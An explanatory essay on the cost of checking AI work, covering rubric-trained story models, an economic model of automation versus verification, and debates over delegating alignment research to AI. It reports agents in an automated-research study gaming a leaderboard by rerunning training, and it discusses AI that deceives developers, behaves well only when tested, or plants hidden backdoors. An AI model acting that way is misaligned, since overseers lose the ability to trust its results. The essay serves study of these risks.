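With a fixed rubric, the model's reward rose almost to the maximum, but its stories stopped improving after a few hundred steps. When the researchers trained a model on a single criterion, overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined, even though the model kept improving on that criterion. Adding a new criterion at about that point changes the target before the model has learned to exploit it.

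Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. Judgements of fiction are subjective and noisy, so training evidently does not require Wei's conditions, though they may make it much easier. Motwani and colleagues tested only models with up to 14 billion parameters, and their trained 4-billion-parameter model lost 60% of its comparisons with an untrained model twice its size. They also accept that the gap between open-ended and checkable work has widened as developers have used more reinforcement learning.

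The stories also show how hard it is to measure progress on open-ended work. When Claude Opus 4.5 compared stories directly, it preferred the trained model's 59.2% of the time. When it graded them with a rubric, it gave the trained model's stories 40.0 out of 100, slightly less than the original model's 40.8. DeepSeek V3.2, also grading with a rubric, gave the trained model's stories 58.1 and the original model's 51.2.

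Mistakes by judges can also make progress look smaller than it is. Suppose graders pick the better product 82% of the time, as GDPval's may do. If a new model's work were really better in 90% of cases, such graders would prefer it in:

0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 75.6%

A shared weakness for long answers could have the opposite effect and exaggerate the progress.

A fair test of Wei's rule would measure the same models on checkable and open-ended tasks that take people equally long. It would judge both kinds of work against the same human standard, because solving 97.6% of a set of problems can't be compared directly with beating an earlier version 70.5% of the time. It would also have to allow for training effort, since AI companies may have improved faster at mathematics because they put more into it. Wei says that nearly all popular benchmarks meet every condition except continuous reward,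 so there are few hard-to-check ones for comparison.

A better experiment would be to improve the check for one open-ended task and see whether training speeds up. Motwani and colleagues have one result that comes close. On HealthBench, a test of health advice, their method raised the score by 14.6% on the full set and by 25.4% on a subset whose criteria several medical professionals had confirmed. This is weak evidence that cleaner criteria help, because the subset also had different questions, and training with an ordinary rubric raised the score slightly less on the subset than on the full set (7.5% against 8.3%).

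### Two costs and four kinds of work

Checking cost may also determine which AI work companies use. Catalini and colleagues model this in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, published in February 2026, by giving every task a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate is:

H / (K × (A + P))

H measures how complicated the task is, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is the company's own data. More computing power makes every task cheaper to automate. The cost to verify, introduced earlier, depends on an expert's wage w, the feedback delay t and the expert's experience S:

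w × t / S

Computing power doesn't appear in this formula.

A company automates a task if automation costs less than paying a person, and checks the result if checking costs less than its checking budget. These two conditions divide work into four kinds. Suppose each task takes a person an hour at $100, the company will spend up to $50 on checking, and its experts have 10 units of experience. A four-hour delay then costs 100 × 4 / 10, or $40. With K = 10, A = 4 and P = 1, a task with a complexity of 500 costs 500 / 50, or $10, to automate. These numbers, like the others below, are invented for illustration.

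| Task | Cost to automate | Feedback delay | Cost to verify | Name in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a failing test | $10 | 1 hour | $10 | Safe Industrial Zone |
| Recommend a price | $50 | 1,000 hours | $10,000 | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Repair a leaking tap | $1,000 | 2 hours | $20 | Human Artisan Zone |
| Advise on the next chief executive | $2,000 | 20,000 hours | $200,000 | Pure Tacit Zone |

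Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that are cheap enough to automate minus the share that are cheap enough to verify. Here both shares are one half, so the gap is zero, even though one of the two tasks that the company would automate is too expensive to check. The tap repair offsets that task in the calculation because it is cheap enough for people to check but too expensive for machines to do. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that the risk comes from tasks in the Runaway Risk Zone, which make up a quarter of this example.

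If computing power grows fiftyfold, the four tasks cost $0.20, $1, $20 and $40 to automate, all below the $100 wage. The tap repair becomes safe to automate, but the advice on the chief executive moves into the Runaway Risk Zone. The gap and the share of tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check both rise to one half.

Automation can also make checking more expensive if people gain experience by doing routine work. In the simpler version of the model, experience settles at:

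(time on routine work + time on practice) / rate at which experience fades

If people spend 60% of their time on routine work and 10% on practice, and experience fades at a rate of 0.07, their experience settles at 10. If automation cuts routine work to 25% of their time, with practice unchanged, their experience settles at 5. The cost of verifying each task then doubles, and the longest feedback delay the company can accept drops from 5 hours to 2.5.

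Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop. They cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. This is evidence that companies are hiring fewer beginners, but it will take years to learn whether they end up with fewer people who can check work well.

The prediction also depends on wages. Elsewhere in the paper, Catalini and colleagues consider the case where wages rise faster than experience. An expert with twice the experience might earn 2.5 times as much, so she would cost 25% more per check. In that case, a less experienced workforce would make checking cheaper, unless a shortage of experts pushed wages up.

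### Why companies might skip the check

The model predicts that companies will often use work without checking it when a check is too expensive. In the example, AI saves the company $50 on each price recommendation, while a check costs $10,000. Suppose the AI has a 1% chance of making a mistake that does $20,000 of damage, and a person never makes that mistake. The expected damage is $200 per recommendation, so a company that had to pay for all of it would use a person. If customers and other businesses bore 90% of the damage, the company's expected share would be $20, and it would save money by using the unchecked recommendation.

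Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend strict liability and compulsory insurance, which would make companies pay for more of the damage and give them a reason to spend more on checking. They also recommend better records of what AI systems do, so that people find errors sooner.

Employees have a similar reason to skip checks. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, give it to AI and check the result, or give it to AI and not check. If she finds a mistake, she has to redo the task. Suppose the task takes her an hour, the AI system is wrong one time in five, and a 15-minute check finds every mistake. Using AI and checking takes her an average of 15 + 0.2 × 60, or 27 minutes, which is much less than an hour. But not checking takes her no time, and the mistakes don't affect her unless somebody holds her responsible for them. In the model,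 small changes in her ability or the AI system's can make her switch abruptly between these choices.

### Could AI make checking cheaper too?

The Catalini model is theoretical, and the paper only sketches several of its later arguments. In a16z crypto's *AI just gave you superpowers*, an interview on an investment firm's site, Catalini says of its predictions that "some things will be right; some things will be wrong". Early commentary has mostly summarised the argument. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's *Import AI 447* (2026) and Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* both explain the paper without testing it.

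One objection is that better AI should make work cheaper to check as well as to produce. Catalini and colleagues allow for this with a second version of the cost to verify, in which a company pays for an expert or an AI checker, whichever is cheaper. The AI checker gets cheaper as computing power grows, so it eventually costs less than the expert on every task.

They argue that this gives companies false confidence, because an AI checker tends to share the mistakes of the system it checks. They represent this by multiplying the rate at which AI systems drift away from what people want by a penalty "much greater than 1", but they don't measure the penalty. Experiments with AI judges have found shared mistakes, but AI filters have also cut the number of bad proofs that experts need to read. The penalty is probably large for some work and small for other work, and their model's prediction depends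 heavily on which kind of work is more common.

*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), another theoretical paper, argues that high checking costs should discourage companies from assembling AI services from several suppliers. This effect should weaken over time if checking is hard only because nobody has yet invested in tools for it.

Part of the conclusion also follows from a definition. Catalini and colleagues class any automated check as machine work, so human checking is whatever remains, and it will always look like the part machines can't speed up. The model can't show how much will remain, which a company would need to know.

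The feedback delay is harder for AI to remove, because faster computers don't make a result that takes five years appear any sooner. But the formula may overstate the delay's effect. GDPval's graders took less than two hours on average to judge a piece of work, although the results of some of that work, such as a business plan, might take months to appear. Their judgments were uncertain but still useful. A company that relies on such judgments pays much less than the formula implies, but it accepts some risk that the expert is wrong.

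### Do people use AI work without checking it?

Survey evidence is mixed. Social Europe's *AI Didn’t Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking* cites a poll of more than 2,000 American workers in which 77% said they reviewed AI-assisted work more carefully than work done by hand. This is evidence against the prediction, though people may overstate how careful they are.

In a survey by the document-software company Foxit, described in TechRadar's *The verification economy is redefining productivity*, executives estimated that AI saved them 4 hours and 36 minutes a week but that they spent 4 hours and 20 minutes checking its output, a net saving of 16 minutes. Other users had a net loss of 14 minutes a week. These are the users' own estimates, and Foxit has a commercial interest in the subject.

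Other surveys suggest that people send a good deal of AI work without giving it much attention. Tech Trenches' blog post *If AI Writes It and Nobody Reads It, What's Your Job?* cites a survey of 6,000 workers in which 41% said they sometimes delivered AI-generated work that they couldn't explain if asked. In another survey, about 53% of 962 office workers admitted sending AI-generated work that was unhelpful, careless or poor. Companies that sell workplace software or coaching paid for both surveys.

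The model predicts that companies will pay for expert checking where liability is high, but such checking can still miss errors. Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* describes errors in a law firm's work that the firm's own review missed and the opposing lawyers caught.

The best records come from software, and they show two different responses to a shortage of reviewers. At the company that tried to double its output with AI, people reviewed a smaller share of changes, as the model would predict. But LinearB, which sells tools for measuring software teams, found longer queues. In its data on 8.1 million pull requests, the slowest quarter of those written by AI agents waited at least 17.6 hours for a review to start, while the slowest quarter of those written without AI waited at least 3.4 hours. Within 30 days, 32.7% of AI pull requests were accepted,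 compared with 84.4% of manual ones. In those teams, much of the AI work that reviewers couldn't get to or didn't like went unused.

The Tech Trenches post reports finding no measurement of how much AI work goes unread. To test the prediction by Catalini and colleagues, a company could take a random sample of the AI work it used last year and record whether anybody checked each item before use, how long the results took to appear, and who bore the losses from any mistakes. If the prediction is right, the unchecked share should be highest where results took longest and somebody else bore the losses.

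## Can people check alignment research done by AI?

Several plans for making advanced AI safe rely on AI systems to do much of the alignment research. These plans work only if people can tell good research from bad. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, outline one such plan:

1. Researchers build AI agents that can run safety experiments, and confirm that the agents aren't secretly working against them.
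2. People and agents together gather evidence on whether the next, more capable generation is safe.
3. If the evidence is good enough, that generation joins the work on its own successor.
4. People hand over the main responsibility once the agents do every part of the research better than they do.

Automating alignment research is attractive because human researchers are scarce and slow. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that AI will greatly speed up the development of more capable AI while safety work is still limited by the pace of human researchers.

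A false acceptance in the second step could do far more harm than in most work. A company that accepts a bad market report will find out when sales are lower than expected, and can write a better one. If it accepts a wrong safety assessment, it may find out only after releasing a system that it can't control.

### Leike's case for delegation

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI and now at Anthropic, argued that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, and that this probably holds for alignment research too. He noted that football fans can see who is winning without being able to play well, shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build, and employers judge their staff in much less time than the staff spend working. If the same is true of alignment research, people could leave most of it to AI systems and spend their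 own time judging the results.

Leike's most relevant example is NeurIPS, the AI conference that sent the same papers to two committees. He estimates that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review (four reviews of three hours each), or about 1% as long. The committees still agreed on 77% of decisions, which he calls incredibly high. But chance alone would produce about 62% agreement, so the reviewers got only about 40% of the way from there to perfect agreement. Leike accepts that they were also judging whether a paper deserved a place at the conference, which is a different question from whether its conclusions were true.

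He also points out that if alignment research is hard to evaluate, human researchers have a problem too. If nobody could recognise a good solution to the alignment problem, a person who found one couldn't convince anyone to use it, and every AI developer would have to solve the problem again. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants people to do all the research themselves, though it doesn't show that evaluation is easy.

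Leike gives cases where checking work is harder than doing it. For example, writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a given squiggle is yours. Work designed to deceive can also be much harder to check than honest work. A malicious AI system could plant a hidden weakness in a new model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would find nothing wrong with the code. If the reviewer is afraid to run the code, rewriting it from scratch could take less work than finding the flaw.

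### Flaws that buyers don't notice

John Wentworth thinks the cases Leike treats as exceptions are closer to typical. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he attributes most of his disagreements with Paul Christiano to their different views of how easy checking is.

Wentworth expects that if he picked a random object in his house, such as his keyboard, water bottle or refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he would find flaws that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He didn't notice them when he bought it, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix them. In the comments, he describes a desk and screen that make him hold his neck at a slight angle. He adjusts without thinking, his neck hurts hours later, and it takes some investigation to find out why.

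He expects the same from alignment research that people delegate to AI systems. They don't fully understand what they want or what to look for, so he expects the work to be bad in ways they don't notice. He still sees a significant chance that people will successfully delegate most alignment work, but he doesn't expect it to work in most cases.

His argument requires only one hard-to-check property that people can't survive without. His candidates include whether a system is strategically deceiving its developers, whether it will build another AI system, and whether, in situations nobody has tested, it understands words like "human" and "dead" as people do.

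Suppose a system is safe only if it has ten properties, and each is missing from one in ten candidate systems, independently of the others. Without any checks, 65% of the candidates are unsafe. Perfect checks on nine of the properties cut that to 10%. A refrigerator company would welcome that improvement, but a 10% chance of losing control of a very powerful AI system is still alarming.

### Replies from Christiano's side

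Readers who sided with Christiano answered that Wentworth's examples show only that checking isn't easy, whereas Christiano had claimed that checking is easier than producing. On their view, an unnoticed flaw in a refrigerator counts against Christiano only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would take less work than finding the flaw. One commenter gave the example of being able to tell that a water bottle didn't leak while having no idea how to make one.

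This answers the general claim about goods, but not Wentworth's worry about alignment. People who can't build a safe AI system may also fail to notice that one they ordered is unsafe, even if noticing is easier than building.

A more practical reply assumes that people can't stop AI progress. Suppose people have AI systems twice as capable as themselves and need to ensure that the next systems, four times as capable as people, are safe. If the current systems are misaligned, research by people alone probably won't be enough. If the current systems are aligned, their help improves the odds. So people should delegate the research to them in either case, even if it is hard to check.

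The argument leaves out a third case, in which the current systems mean well but produce convincing research that is wrong. That research could make people confident enough to release a system they would otherwise have held back. Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with this case.

Another commenter argued that incomplete checks are still useful because developers who catch the simpler forms of deception learn that their training method tends to produce deceptive systems. They can then change the method or stop. But the commenter also thought that developers committed to building a powerful system anyway were unlikely to find everything that mattered. The two sides are closer than the original post suggests, and much depends on whether developers would stop.

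Christiano has pointed out that someone who tries as hard as possible to make a computer chip that looks useful will usually end up making a useful one, because a convincing fake is harder to make. That seems right for chips, which a buyer can run and time. Only some alignment research can be tested like that.

### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it:

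| Kind of research | What the evaluator asks | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | Did the score improve? | Training a model to stop agreeing with users who are wrong |
| Normal science | Do the data fit the hypothesis, and does it predict anything new? | Finding out why a model hides its mistakes |
| Conceptual research | Does the reasoning hold up when people think it through? | Deciding what tests on today's models show about far more capable ones |

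Carlsmith puts much of the work on making AI more capable in the first group, biology and physics in the second, and philosophy and predictions about the distant future in the third. Mathematics belongs with normal science because people have strong methods for checking it.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* classifies work as conceptual based on how people can evaluate it, whatever skills it took to produce. Einstein's theory of relativity took a great deal of abstract thought, but it isn't conceptual in this sense because astronomers could test it by measuring how the sun bends starlight.

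One project can include all three kinds. Researchers on weak-to-strong generalisation train a strong model on the answers of a weaker one and see whether it outperforms its teacher. This imitates a future in which people have to train systems that know more than they do. The score is the performance gap recovered:

(student − teacher) / (strong model trained on correct answers − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the student gets 75%, and the same strong model trained on correct answers gets 80%, the student has closed 15 points of a 20-point gap, for a score of 0.75. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike lists this among the areas of alignment research where progress can now be measured.

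Raising the score is number-go-up work, and finding out why a method raises it is normal science. But calculating the score requires correct answers, so researchers can do it only for questions that somebody can already grade. It is partly a conceptual question whether a method that works on those questions will also work where nobody knows the answers.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the first two kinds, because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. He proposes using automated researchers on these first, partly to find better ways of evaluating conceptual work. For instance, they could test which kinds of AI assistance help experts find flaws in an argument.

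Researchers could also study the process that produces the work. A patient who can't judge a diagnosis may still trust a doctor with a good record. In the same way, researchers could study whether a model that answers honestly when people can check its answers also does so when checking is harder. Carlsmith thinks this approach could be very powerful, but it fails if a model behaves well only when it expects somebody to check.

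### Anthropic's automated researchers

The best evidence so far comes from research where progress can be measured with a score. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an Anthropic study in which AI agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included lying under pressure, inventing claims that a source doesn't support, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

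For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up, and trained the model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result and posted it on a leaderboard that all five agents could see.

The score came from three to five benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the training had closed:

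(trained model's score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap. The program then combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the values and takes a root. If a method closes 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 of the gaps on three benchmarks, its total is 0.29, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.37. If it makes no progress on one of them, the total is zero. This discourages an agent from improving on one benchmark and neglecting the rest.

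A method also had to pass tests of general knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, so that an agent couldn't succeed with a method that left the model safe but useless. Each failure had a benchmark that the agents never saw.

The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The methods chosen for further testing also kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times as large. When another AI system tried to provoke the bad behaviour in simulated conversations, these methods did better than the untrained model in almost every case.

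To compare the agents with people, the team collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had at least a year of experience in AI safety, had written a paper on one of the failures, and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents overtook the human ideas after an average of 6.4 hours.

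Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't see their results and try again. The agents' figure for each failure was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Suppose every method were equally good and the scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points (an invented figure). The best of 150 would then typically score about 5 points higher than the best of four. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability tests and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat.

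Chen and colleagues think the result mainly supports a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the human researchers were paid $150. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

Most of the human checking happened before the search began. People read about 25 questions and 25 model answers from each benchmark before accepting it. With four to six benchmarks per failure, they had to read roughly 2,000 to 3,000 items in total, once each. The agents then produced 1,601 methods that a program could score.

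The program missed some damage. The instruction-following test used 200 questions, too few to detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Scores fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any single drop could be due to chance, but drops in all ten make a real loss likely.

The agents sometimes cheated too. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had repeated the same training run to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. But the monitor used the same model as the agents, so it may have missed some cheating.

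Chen and colleagues' study shows that AI agents can do useful alignment research when people have already decided what to measure and built the tests. They accept that this finding may not apply to work that is hard to supervise. The results look quite different for open-ended questions. Kirgis and colleagues' agents wrote papers on two such questions, and experts rejected the papers.

### Adding up the evidence for safety

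Bowkis and colleagues give two examples of conceptual tasks on which human judgement is likely to be systematically wrong. The first is judging what honesty tests and experiments on weaker models show about a dangerous system, since developers can't safely release it to see whether it misbehaves. The second is combining many such findings into one probability that the system is safe.

The second task can go wrong even if every finding is correct. Suppose five tests each have a 20% chance of passing an unsafe system. If the tests are independent, the chance that an unsafe system passes all five is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But suppose all five rely on the assumption that the system doesn't know it is being tested, and there is a 10% chance that an unsafe system does know and behaves well throughout. Its chance of passing all five is then at least 10%, more than 300 times as high. A reviewer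 could confirm each of the five results without noticing their shared assumption.

Bowkis and colleagues expect such mistakes to be harder to spot in AI research than in human research, partly because training rewards whatever reviewers approve. If reviewers catch nine in ten calculation errors but only one in ten bad assumptions, training will remove most of the calculation errors and leave most of the bad assumptions. The remaining mistakes will then be mainly the kind reviewers miss.

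AI systems may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for deceptive behaviour in a file called "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model under test. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, as Zhang and colleagues found with professional tasks.

Leike thinks people can manage these problems for now. He wrote in January 2026 that his team had made little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria, despite working on them for much of 2025. But he argues that people will be able to understand the work of an automated researcher about as good as they are, because alignment research is their own field. Decisions that depend on research taste also take up only a small part of his team's time.

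A reader objected that nobody can check all such decisions, because they come up throughout a project, down to which results to plot and which odd patterns to mention. Leike replied that most of them don't matter much, and that people would keep evaluating the important results as automation increases, which would let them correct shared errors. That is plausible for errors that experts eventually notice.

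Even experts can miss an error for years. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found the flaw. In the comments on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, another of Leike's posts, one person said philosophy and cryptography are full of arguments that look good but have hidden flaws. Another replied that recognising a good encryption scheme is clearly easier than inventing one. Both can be right, because cryptographers let rivals attack a published scheme for years before relying on it. A successful attack is hard to dispute, whereas philosophers often disagree about whether an objection succeeds.

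Since human approval is unreliable on these tasks, Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for them. Developers could train agents on work that people can check and try to predict whether the skill carries over to the harder tasks. Or they could divide hard judgements into easier ones, as in debate, though Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods don't yet deal well with pieces of evidence that rest on the same assumptions.

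Their paper offers arguments but does not measure how often experts miss such flaws in AI-written safety assessments. Researchers could estimate this by planting known flaws in some assessments and asking experts to review them alongside sound ones. The estimate would probably be too low, because researchers could plant only flaws they already knew about.
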